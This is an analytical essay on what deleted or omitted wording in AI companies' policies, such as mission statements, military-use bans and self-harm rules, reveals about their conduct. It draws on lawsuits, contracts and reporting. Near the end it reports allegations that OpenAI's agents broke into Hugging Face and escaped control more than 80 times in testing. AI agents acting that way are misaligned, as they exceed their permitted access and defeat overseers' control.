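According to Willison's comparison, OpenAI's filing for 2016 mentioned helping the world build "safe AI technology". In the filing for 2018, OpenAI dropped a passage about openly sharing its plans and capabilities. It first added the word "safely" in the filing for 2022, in a sentence about benefiting humanity. In the filing for 2024, it removed both "safely" and the earlier phrase about "safe AI technology".

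Someone had added the word only two years earlier, which makes it a little more likely that someone at OpenAI noticed when it disappeared. But the statement had changed repeatedly and the word had appeared in only two filings, so it was hardly a founding promise. The phrase about safe technology had lasted much longer, so its loss is arguably more significant.

The replacement wording dates from the 2018 Charter, so the drafters could copy it instead of composing a new mission without the word. That doesn't show why they copied it when they did.

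### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Anthropic and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, including to test their models before release, share information about managing risks, and research bias and discrimination. In early March 2025, The Midas Project noticed that these commitments were no longer on the page where Anthropic listed its voluntary pledges.

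President Trump had taken office six weeks earlier and immediately revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. The obvious suspicion was that Anthropic wanted to distance itself from Biden's policies.

After the deletion became news, Anthropic said that it remained committed to the pledges and that its transparency pages still reflected its progress on them. It promised to add a section showing where its work matched the pledges, to prevent further confusion.

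A spokesperson gave this reply only after outsiders had complained. Anthropic said it meant to keep the commitments but did not explain why it had deleted the list, which was what critics were asking. The reply is compatible with a wish to avoid annoying the new administration, because a company can keep a promise while preferring not to advertise who asked for it.

The reply is still useful evidence of what Anthropic planned to do. Anthropic restated the commitments in public, so critics could hold it to them, and made a small promise about its website that anyone could check. A reader might reasonably have taken the deletion as some evidence that Anthropic was abandoning the pledges, but after the reply, the deletion alone was much weaker evidence of that, whatever the reason for it.

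### What drafters can and cannot know

Company drafters rarely discuss their work in detail, and those who do are usually defending a particular decision. Legal scholars have gotten fuller accounts from the people who draft American laws. *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman, 2013) surveyed 137 congressional counsels about how they write statutes and whether they follow the rules judges use to interpret them. The counsels described their general practice, so they had less reason than a company spokesperson to defend any one text.

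Many of the counsels deliberately repeated themselves, either to be sure of covering everything or because a politician or an interest group wanted a particular word in the text. Judges, however, often assume that every word in a law adds something to its meaning. The counsels also often didn't know the names of the rules that judges were applying to their lists and phrases.

If company documents are similar to legislation, readers should be cautious about treating each deleted word as a deleted rule. A drafter might cut "safely" because another phrase seemed to cover it, without realising that outsiders valued the word itself. But the comparison is limited, because a policy team of a few people can control a text far more closely than Congress can.

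Testimony is most useful for showing whether an omission was a knowing choice. Karnofsky called the move away from unilateral commitments the biggest change in version 3.0 and explained it on the day of publication, so the deletion cannot have been an oversight. A drafter can also establish that an omission was accidental or that a team ran out of time, though readers should want some supporting evidence when the excuse is convenient.

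Motive is harder to infer because companies with different motives give the same reasons. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a company dropped a promise for the public good or for profit. Suppose also that the company would claim to have acted for the public good with probability 0.95 if it had, and with probability 0.85 if it had acted for profit. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so hearing the claim raises the probability that the company acted for the public good only from 0.5 to about 0.53.

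Details that a self-interested speaker would rather leave out can be stronger evidence of honesty. If an honest drafter would volunteer an embarrassing fact with probability 0.3 and a dishonest one with probability 0.1, hearing it triples the odds that the drafter is honest. But this is evidence only about one person's candour. An honest drafter may not know why the board agreed, and may misjudge how far the company's finances made the argument seem convincing.

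## Whether omissions predict what companies do

Even an honest drafter may not know what a company will do after it deletes a rule. Readers can only find out by watching what the company does next. If an omission reveals a plan, companies that drop a rule should later do what it prohibited more often than companies that keep it.

Suppose 40 companies ban military use of their models (the numbers are invented). Ten drop the ban, and six of them sign a military contract within two years. So do six of the 30 that keep the ban. The signing rates are 60% and 20%, so a dropped ban would be a useful warning. The likelihood ratio is 3.5, because six of the 12 companies that signed had dropped the ban (50%), compared with four of the 28 that didn't sign (14%).

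The result depends on which cases are chosen, so researchers have to choose them without regard to how they turned out. A reporter who starts from the 12 military contractors and reads their old policies will find six deleted bans, but will miss the four companies that deleted theirs and didn't become military contractors.

Researchers also have to record what each company was doing before it changed the text. If four of six companies were already working for the army, their deletions brought policy into line with existing practice and did not predict anything.

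### Military clauses at four companies

Bans on military use are well suited to testing whether omissions predict what companies do, because military contracts have dates and often leave public records. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all restricted such use and since loosened their restrictions.

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024), the new version still prohibited developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned warfare or the military. OpenAI did not announce the deletion. It was part of a rewrite of the whole page, which the company said would make the policy clearer and more readable. A deletion in a general rewrite is usually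 weak evidence that a company plans to do what it had prohibited.

In this case, OpenAI supplied better evidence within a week. A spokesperson told The Intercept that the company wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that one goal of the update was to allow such discussions. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, suggested at the time that the new wording left room for OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not directly develop weapons. Her forecast was accurate, and she made it before any contract was public, without the benefit of hindsight.

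Gizmodo, citing WIRED, reported that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models in 2023, before the change, through Microsoft, which offered them to the government under its own terms. OpenAI's own deals came later. Fortune (2024) reported in October that the company increasingly wanted to sell to the American military, and in December OpenAI announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) dates OpenAI's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, to June 2025, 17 months after the deletion. The old clause would have ruled this work out.

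On February 27, 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. The company says the agreement prohibits using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI revised the language on surveillance a few days later. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) argues that the wording still allows any use the government considers legal.

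In 2018, some Google employees revolted over the company's contract to work on a military drone programme. In response, Google abandoned that work and published principles in which it promised not to pursue technology whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Bloomberg's *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* called the promise about weapons explicit but asked which norms Google had in mind. It also described the principles as an attempt to keep winning government contracts while calming the staff.

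Google removed both promises in February 2025. The same day, Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. Five months later, Google signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and in 2026 it agreed to put its tools on classified networks.

The old pledge might not have prevented the 2025 contract. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), based on records the outlet obtained through a lawsuit, describes prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". Google could have argued that injuring people was not the main purpose of such tools. Google had also shared a Pentagon cloud-computing contract with three other companies since December 2022, when the pledge was still in force.

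Meta changed its practice without deleting its rule, so a reader who only compared versions of its policy would have missed the change. The usage policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibited military and warfare uses. In November 2024, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, could use Llama. The ban was still in the policy for Llama 4 in April 2025, and the next month Meta and Anduril announced that they would develop headsets for soldiers.

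Anthropic also loosened its rules by making exceptions. In June 2024, it began allowing selected government agencies to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, but kept other rules, such as its ban on designing weapons. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude through the software company Palantir in November 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used special models called Claude Gov, under an addendum that exempted it from some of the restrictions that apply to civilian users. That July, Anthropic won its own Pentagon contract for up to $200 million.

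In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic eventually agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, for which it believed Claude was not yet safe. It kept these exceptions despite Defense Secretary Hegseth's ultimatum in February 2026, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

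The dispute is still in the courts. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic petitioned against that decision on October 13. In late November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said the full court would probably rehear the case.

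| Company | Change to its rules | Known military use before | What followed | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024: deleted "military and warfare" | Pentagon tests through Microsoft in 2023 | Pentagon contract, June 2025 | Text changed after the tests but before the contract |
| Google | February 2025: deleted pledges on weapons and surveillance | Drone programme until 2018, cloud contract from 2022 | Pentagon contract, July 2025 | Text changed after earlier work but before the new contract |
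| Meta | November 2024: made an exception but kept the ban | Researchers linked to the Chinese army | Access for US defence users | Both changed together |
| Anthropic | June 2024: made exceptions | None known | Use through Palantir, November 2024; Pentagon contract, July 2025 | Text changed first |

### One contract, several policies

All four companies relaxed their rules before or as they openly took on new defence work. That fits the idea that loosened rules are evidence of plans, but the 2025 contracts complicate it.

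The Pentagon signed similar agreements that summer with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. OpenAI and Google had deleted their bans, while Anthropic had made exceptions to its rules. In Davidson and colleagues' comparison of developers' terms that November, xAI had no entry for weapons development. All four agreed to build prototypes to improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to The Intercept. Among the four, knowing whether a company had deleted a military clause would not have helped a reader predict whether it would sign.

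The limits that Anthropic kept were a better guide to its later conduct. When the Pentagon wanted to extend the work to classified networks, it quickly reached agreements with the other three companies but not with Anthropic. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported that 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI workload had left Anthropic by September. The judges who ruled against the company found that the Pentagon excluded it for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

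Anthropic kept its limits, but that does not imply that Claude would play no part in killing. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". A ban on lethal *autonomous* warfare does not clearly exclude that use if a person makes the final decision.

The companies were also dealing with the same customer. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for "all lawful uses" when it added ChatGPT to its own AI platform. Growing military demand may have prompted both the new rules and the new contracts. If so, a company that deleted a rule and later signed a contract might not have had a settled plan to sign one when it made the deletion.

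### Dropped clauses with no known sequel

Cases where a company dropped a clause without then changing its behavior are hard to find, partly because newspapers rarely report on contracts that were never signed. The best candidate is Anthropic's pause commitment, which the company removed nine months before it paused the general release of new advanced models. Another is the list of White House commitments that Anthropic deleted from its website in March 2025. The company later said it still stood by them, and there seems to be no public evidence that the deletion led it to abandon them.

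Google's promise about surveillance is harder to classify. Outsiders can't say with much confidence whether Google has broken it, because Google never specified which international norms it meant and the government has heavily redacted the contract records.

The answer can also depend on how long researchers wait. If they had given OpenAI 12 months to sign a Pentagon contract after it deleted "military and warfare", they would have found none, but within 18 months they would have found one. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how long to wait and what conduct to count. If they can wait indefinitely and count any defence work, they will eventually find some at almost every large technology company.

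### When the text stays and the conduct departs from it

Companies can also depart from a text without changing it. At the Seoul summit in 2024, xAI agreed to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limitations. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a model card, where developers normally report such information. It published the card six weeks later, on August 20.

Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft safety framework, and xAI removed those thresholds only in August, after releasing the model. A search for omissions in July would have found nothing wrong with the framework, because the thresholds were still there. xAI had a partial defence because, as The Midas Project had pointed out, the draft covered only future models not yet in development.

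One release can't show how often this happens. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined all 16 companies that signed the commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. For example, companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety" teams, who deal with harmful uses of a product. A company met that indicator if it identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to act.

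Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on 30 indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They gave a source and a quotation for every score, and the whole team discussed disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. The companies had all signed nearly the same text, so differences in wording can't explain the 70-point gap.

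The average does not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and just one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. The lowest scores were for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, but a company may have good security and say little about it to avoid helping thieves. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none met more than two of the three indicators.)

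High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, partly because companies that make no such models passed automatically. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for positive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, passed the indicator on protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

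The two researchers agreed on 75.6% of the scores before discussion. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to vague commitments and uneven documentation.

Because the study relies only on what companies publish, it can't show how often they depart from principles whose text hasn't changed. It mostly measures another kind of omission, which is what companies leave out when they report on keeping their promises. To check what companies do, researchers need information that the companies don't control.

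### Counter-accounting

Researchers who study corporate reporting look for omissions with a method called *counter-accounting*. They compare a company's official reports with outside sources, such as court records, newspapers and government agencies. Anything important that appears only in the outside sources counts as an omission.

*Sustainability reports as simulacra?* (Boiral, 2013) applied the method to 23 sustainability reports for 2007, 11 from energy companies and 12 from mining companies. All had received a top grade, A or A+, under the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used standard under which companies should report bad news as well as good. Five researchers searched for damaging events from that year, such as spills, lawsuits and conflicts with local residents. They counted an event only if it clearly involved the company, fell under one of the standard's indicators and appeared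 in at least two independent sources.

Of 116 such events, the companies clearly reported 10%, described 36% so incompletely or misleadingly that a reader could hardly have recognised the problem, and left out 54% altogether. BP, for example, reported a $12 million fine in Alaska. RWE, a German energy company under investigation for abusing its market position, wrote only that the European Commission was "demanding" independent operators for its networks. Shell, which had the most omissions, did not mention that the French competition authority had accused it of fixing kerosene prices.

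These omissions are better evidence of a knowing choice than a topic missing from a set of AI principles is. The companies must have known about most of the lawsuits and investigations, they were supposed to report them under the standard, and they had room to do so in reports that averaged more than 100 pages. But Boiral's team looked only for events that had attracted outside attention, so the 10% may not apply to problems that nobody outside the companies noticed.

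Boiral started with known events and looked for them in the reports, so the 90% figure is the share of those events that went unreported, not the chance that a given omission hides something. Suppose a reader has a list of 1,000 possible problems, of which 50 really happened. If companies fail to report 90% of those, they will be silent about 45 real problems and 950 that never happened. The chance that any one silence hides a problem is 45 out of 995, or about 4.5%, slightly below the 5% the reader started with. Silence would be reassuring if companies always reported their problems, but when they rarely do, a reader can learn almost nothing from it.

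Allmendinger and colleagues used a form of counter-accounting when they compared AI incidents with securities filings. The Intercept's work on the Pentagon contracts is another example. In 2025, Google publicly described its contract in general terms, as a way to address "defense challenges" and improve efficiency. The records show that Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on adversaries' use of AI and to take part in simulated exercises. OpenAI's amended contract allows its engineers to work inside military commands.

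Outside sources can be wrong as well. One document the Pentagon released describes OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first told The Intercept that this was the signed contract, then retracted the statement. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say it was a draft and that the final contract doesn't contain the phrase. Under Boiral's rule of two independent sources, a researcher would have to leave the phrase out until another document confirmed it.

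### Four companies and one main customer

The military cases are too few to show how often a loosened rule leads to the conduct it once prohibited. All four companies went on to do defence work, but if the true rate were only 50%, four out of four would still happen about 6% of the time. That calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and were chosen at random, but most of the demand came from the American military, and these companies attract attention partly because of their defence work. None of the four kept a complete ban in practice, so there is nothing to compare the rate with.

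A single case is enough to disprove a general rule, however, and Meta's exception shows that an intact ban does not guarantee unchanged conduct.

Estimating the size of any effect would take a much larger sample. If companies later did what a clause had prohibited in 60% of cases where they removed the clause, but in only 30% of cases where they left it unchanged, researchers would need about 42 cases of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Zhu's study of safety frameworks could supply the cases. It lists 230 commitments that companies weakened, removed or relocated and about as many that they retained, but Zhu classified them by their wording, not by what the companies did later.

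Nobody seems to have followed up those commitments to see what happened. Many concern internal practices that outsiders can't observe. The commitments also come from only seven companies, so they provide far fewer independent cases than the totals suggest.

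## How law and courts treat silence and deleted text

American judges draw conclusions from what a text leaves out, under conditions much like those historians set for an argument from silence. But judges are usually trying to determine what a rule covers or whether an event happened, and they can often do so without deciding why anyone left the words out.

### Lists, deletions and official silence

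Under the legal principle *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, mentioning one item in a group excludes the others. The U.S. Supreme Court illustrated this with a zoo in *NLRB v. SW General* (2017). A sign at the entrance invites visitors to see the elephant, lion, hippo and giraffe, and a temporary sign adds that the giraffe is sick. Visitors would reasonably assume the other animals are well.

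The case was about who may temporarily fill a vacant federal post. The post's "first assistant" takes over automatically, but the president may choose certain other officials instead. The law bars most people from serving temporarily once the president has nominated them for the permanent job, and says that this ban applies "notwithstanding" the rule about first assistants. The National Labor Relations Board, whose temporary general counsel had stayed on after being nominated, argued that the ban covered only first assistants because it mentioned only that rule.

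The Court disagreed. The principle applies only when the context makes it reasonable to think that the drafters left something out in order to exclude it, and here the omission had a better explanation. Under the law, a first assistant "shall" take over, which contradicts the ban, so the drafters needed to specify which rule applied. The president only "may" choose the other officials, which does not contradict the ban. Similarly, if a usage policy states that "even if you are a doctor, you may not use the model to diagnose patients without human review", nobody should conclude that nurses may.

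Congress removed language from an earlier draft that had expressly limited the ban to first assistants, and the Court took the removal as a sign that the final ban covered everyone. The Board objected that senators had been asking for more flexibility, not less. The Court replied that the law was a compromise and that the enacted text counts, whatever particular legislators wanted. Two senators who spoke one after the other had described the provision in contradictory ways. The Court could therefore determine how the deletion changed the rule without determining any legislator's motive, and readers of a usage policy can often do the same.

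The Court was much more cautious about Congress's silence after the law passed. Three presidents had nominated 112 people who were serving in a way the Court now held unlawful, and Congress had not objected. The Court said the Senate might not have noticed, or might not have wanted to reject a qualified candidate to make a point. It contrasted this with an earlier case about a practice that presidents and the Senate had argued over for generations. By the same reasoning, a company's failure to correct a critic's reading of its policy is weak evidence that the critic is right, unless the company was clearly paying attention to the debate.

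### Missing entries in records

Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts, but they make an exception for business records. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) requires that the information come from someone with knowledge, at or near the time of the event, and that making such records be a regular practice. Under Rule 803(7), a party can also use a missing entry in such records to show that something did not happen.

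*Absence Of Business Records*, a section of a legal reference work, gives the example of a trial for stealing a rental car. To show that no customer had hired the car, a witness may testify that the company's computer shows no rental at the time. The rule's drafters considered a missing entry satisfactory evidence when the record "would ordinarily" mention the matter.

For the absence of an entry to be admitted as evidence, the business must regularly record matters of the kind in question. North Carolina's version of the rule, quoted in UNC School of Government's *Absence of Records*, also requires that the business regularly preserve them. A judge can still exclude the evidence if the circumstances suggest that the record is untrustworthy.

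A safety framework would rarely qualify, because it isn't a running record of events, but a log of every test engineers run before releasing a model might. If the log had no entry for a test on a particular model, that would be evidence that nobody ran the test, though it wouldn't show whether they forgot it or skipped it on purpose.

Quimbee's *United States v. Muñoz-Franco* describes a bank fraud case in which the defendants accepted that the prosecution could use the bank's board minutes, but disputed that it could use what the minutes left out. Minutes often record decisions without the discussion that led to them, so an AI company's directors may have discussed a deleted safety promise at length even if the minutes don't mention it.

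A similar rule for public records requires evidence of a "diligent search", according to U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*. This would also be a sensible standard for critics of AI companies, who should be able to say which of a company's documents they searched before claiming that it has no rule on a subject.

### Pure omissions and half-truths

A plaintiff can also sue a company over its silence. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a strict limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018, it announced that customers were contracting for less storage, partly because the market for high-sulphur fuel oil had declined.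 Its share price then fell by 41%.

Moab, an investor, sued under a securities fraud rule. The rule prohibits false statements and the omission of important facts needed to keep "the statements made" from being misleading. The Court held unanimously that the rule covers *half-truths*, which are true as far as they go but leave out critical qualifications, but not *pure omissions*, in which a speaker says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no special meaning.

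An AI company that releases a model without publishing any safety results has made a pure omission. If it announces that the model passed its tests on biological weapons and hacking but omits that it failed a third test in the same series, it has told a half-truth. Readers have much better grounds to complain about the half-truth because they can point to a statement that misled them. For the same reason, omitting a topic from a short set of principles will rarely amount to deception by itself.

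The Court reached this result by arguing from silence. A related law expressly makes companies liable for omitting required facts from the statements they file when registering shares for sale. The fraud rule has no such language, and the official summary calls that omission "telling". The inference is fairly strong because the related law shows that the drafters could easily have covered pure omissions.

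A separate regulation required Macquarie to report known trends likely to affect its business. Moab also argued that investors know about this duty, so they read silence as a sign that there is no such trend. The Court answered that a duty to disclose doesn't automatically make silence misleading under the fraud rule, although the securities regulator can still punish a company for breaking the duty. Moab's argument is relevant to AI companies because some now have legal duties to publish.

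As a matter of probability, though, Moab had a point. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 companies have had a serious incident. If nobody reports incidents, readers learn nothing from silence, and the chance that a silent company had one stays at 10%. If the law requires reports and nine of the ten comply, only one of the 91 silent companies had an incident, or about 1.1%. A duty to disclose can therefore make silence reassuring, whereas in the economists' unravelling argument silence is a bad sign. The duty also makes it more serious when a silent company turns out to have had an incident, because the company was supposed to disclose it.

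### *Raine v. OpenAI*

The clearest case of lawyers using deleted text as proof of intent is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They amended their complaint in October to add the history of OpenAI's instructions on self-harm. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's law firm, quotes three versions:

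| Version | Instructions on self-harm |
|---|---|
| Guidelines used from July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm" |
| Model Spec, May 8, 2024 | Give users "a space" to "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. Do not "change or quit the conversation". Do "not encourage or enable self-harm" |
| Model Spec, February 12, 2025 | Self-harm is not in the section on "disallowed content". "Take extra care in risky situations" and "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". Never change or quit the conversation. The assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm" |

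The Raines argue that OpenAI removed a clear refusal rule in May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, and weakened its protections again two months before Adam's death. They say it did so to keep users engaged. An unsigned *News Alert* (2025) from the family's side announced the amendment and described it as changing the legal theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The family had first alleged that OpenAI rushed out a product without caring enough whether it was safe, and now alleges that it deliberately removed safeguards.

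The amended complaint makes seven claims, including defective design, negligence and wrongful death, and none requires proof that OpenAI meant to hurt anyone. Intent could still affect punitive damages, which California allows for malice, oppression or fraud.

The main difficulty for the Raines' theory is that OpenAI kept its categorical instruction that ChatGPT "must not" encourage self-harm, which was in force when Adam died. The news alert states that OpenAI had "downgraded" this ban to merely taking care, but the complaint acknowledges that the ban was still there. The complaint also says that OpenAI "relocated" self-harm to another section, so the February change was partly a move within one document. The topic's absence from the original section's list shows that the section did not rule it out, but not that OpenAI had permitted ChatGPT to encourage self-harm.

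The old rule may also have been narrower than the Raines suggest. They say it required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote covers requests for "inappropriate content", defined as content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. A teenager who confides that he feels suicidal isn't obviously asking for that. If the rule did not cover such conversations, the May 2024 text added instructions on a subject the old one had barely addressed.

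The complaint is not entirely consistent about what OpenAI removed. In one passage, the Raines say that the Model Spec required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests but barred it from asking users what they meant. In another, they say that OpenAI had eliminated the rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of self-harm. Both can be true if "requests" is narrower than "discussion", but then OpenAI removed less than the family's main claim suggests.

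The Raines have a better argument about how the instructions worked together. They say that OpenAI told ChatGPT to stay in conversations about suicide and also not to make things worse, and that OpenAI knew the second instruction was ineffective. A model can refuse outright more easily than it can judge what counts as encouragement, especially over thousands of messages. On the day the Raines filed the original suit, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This supports a claim that the new design was dangerous and that OpenAI should have known it, but is weaker support for a claim that OpenAI wanted the result.

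According to the complaint, ChatGPT discouraged Adam from letting his family find out and offered to help him write a farewell note. If so, ChatGPT broke the rule that OpenAI had kept. The fault may then lie in how OpenAI trained and tested the model, and the wording of the Model Spec can't show that.

The dates also only partly fit the second revision. The Raines report that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, and they connect the rise to the February text. But they also say ChatGPT was already discussing methods of suicide with him in January. The February revision can't have caused that, although the one from May 2024 might have. A new specification doesn't change a model until the company trains or instructs the model to follow it. And Adam's distress could have been growing for other reasons.

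The revisions are nevertheless good evidence of a knowing choice. OpenAI wrote new passages about users in distress, so it is very unlikely to have changed its approach by accident. Its motive is much less certain. A company that cared mainly about engagement would have a reason to stop ChatGPT from ending these conversations, but so would one that thought "I can't answer that" was a cruel reply to somebody in despair. The timing is suggestive, but the May 2024 text was the first Model Spec and replaced all the old guidelines, so its date isn't evidence about the self-harm changes in particular.

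Internal records could distinguish between these motives. The Raines allege that OpenAI's own data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises after May 2024. They make this allegation "on information and belief", which means they expect to prove it but don't yet claim direct knowledge. Emails about why the drafters changed the rule, or tests comparing the old and new instructions, would be far better evidence than the wording.

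OpenAI's first public response, a post published on the day of the suit, did not explain the revisions. It said the company's priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025) and listed safeguards OpenAI hoped to improve. In its court answer that November, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death, blamed misuse of the product and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These arguments concern causation and could succeed or fail whether or not the Raines are right about why OpenAI changed the text.

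The case is still at an early stage. In February 2026, the court combined it with 11 others for joint management, which OpenAI supported and Matthew Raine opposed. The order suspended challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over (published with San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). No court appears to have ruled on whether the revisions show intent.

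### Statements set against conduct

State governments have mostly used OpenAI's words differently. Rather than arguing from what OpenAI deleted, they compare what it said with what it did.

In November 2026, California sued over the July cyberattack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. It calls those assurances misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". To prove this, the state needs the assurances, the policies and evidence that OpenAI violated them, but it does not need to explain why a sentence was removed.

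California's case against OpenAI may also involve a half-truth. According to Xinhua's summary of the complaint in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. A reader who saw only the public figure would have underestimated the number of incidents by about two thirds. Whether the disclosure was a half-truth depends on whether OpenAI implied that the 27 were all of them, and on whether both counts define an incident the same way. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, along with other remedies.

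Eight other states sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. As evidence that these claims were a façade, the states cite OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status and a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which they say it did not fulfil. The pledge is probably the better evidence, because it can be compared with the computing power the researchers received. The states share lawyers and large parts of their complaints are identical, so the eight suits are closer to one accusation than to eight independent ones. Florida had raised similar concerns in June.

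Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which was at trial in May 2026, contrasted the company's founding mission with its later pursuit of profit. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, wrote during the trial that new evidence detailed how OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. This is a critic's view of the evidence, not a ruling. But a trial can bring out private records from when executives were making public promises, and those records can be much better evidence of what the executives meant than a later edit to the mission statement.

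### The duty to explain a revision

Until recently, AI companies could revise their safety frameworks without explaining the changes. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to review their frameworks at least once a year. According to Zhu, they must attach a changelog to each update, saying how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

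California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, for example if a company fails to publish a required document or follow its own framework. The European code is voluntary and has no fines of its own. But the EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies comply with, allows developers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

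SB 53 also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. In the first public dispute over the law, reported by Fortune (2026) in February, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it with the GPT-5.3-Codex model. The model had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk, at which OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against a model going rogue, but OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called its own wording "ambiguous". Ambiguous wording can be useful to a company if breaking a clear promise could lead to a fine.

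These duties change what a reader can infer from silence less than one might expect. SB 53 does not define a "material modification", and a company can justify a revision in general terms without mentioning each promise it dropped, so an unmentioned deletion isn't necessarily a breach. Zhu found that the strict rate of silent change was 60% across three revisions made before the law took effect and 67% across five made after. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but there is no sign that it reduced silent changes.

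### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change and its direction, which would go further than either law. A redline would satisfy this duty. When Anthropic revised its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline marked all five material changes, but its written notes, on the strict reading, omitted two of them.

The clerical work seems modest. The eight revisions that came with an account averaged 49 material changes each, which a company's staff could presumably list in a few days. Deciding whether a revision strengthens or weakens a commitment would be harder, since it can do both in different respects, and a company would prefer to call a weakening a clarification. Zhu also warns that companies might comply in form only, by marking every edit without showing which ones matter.

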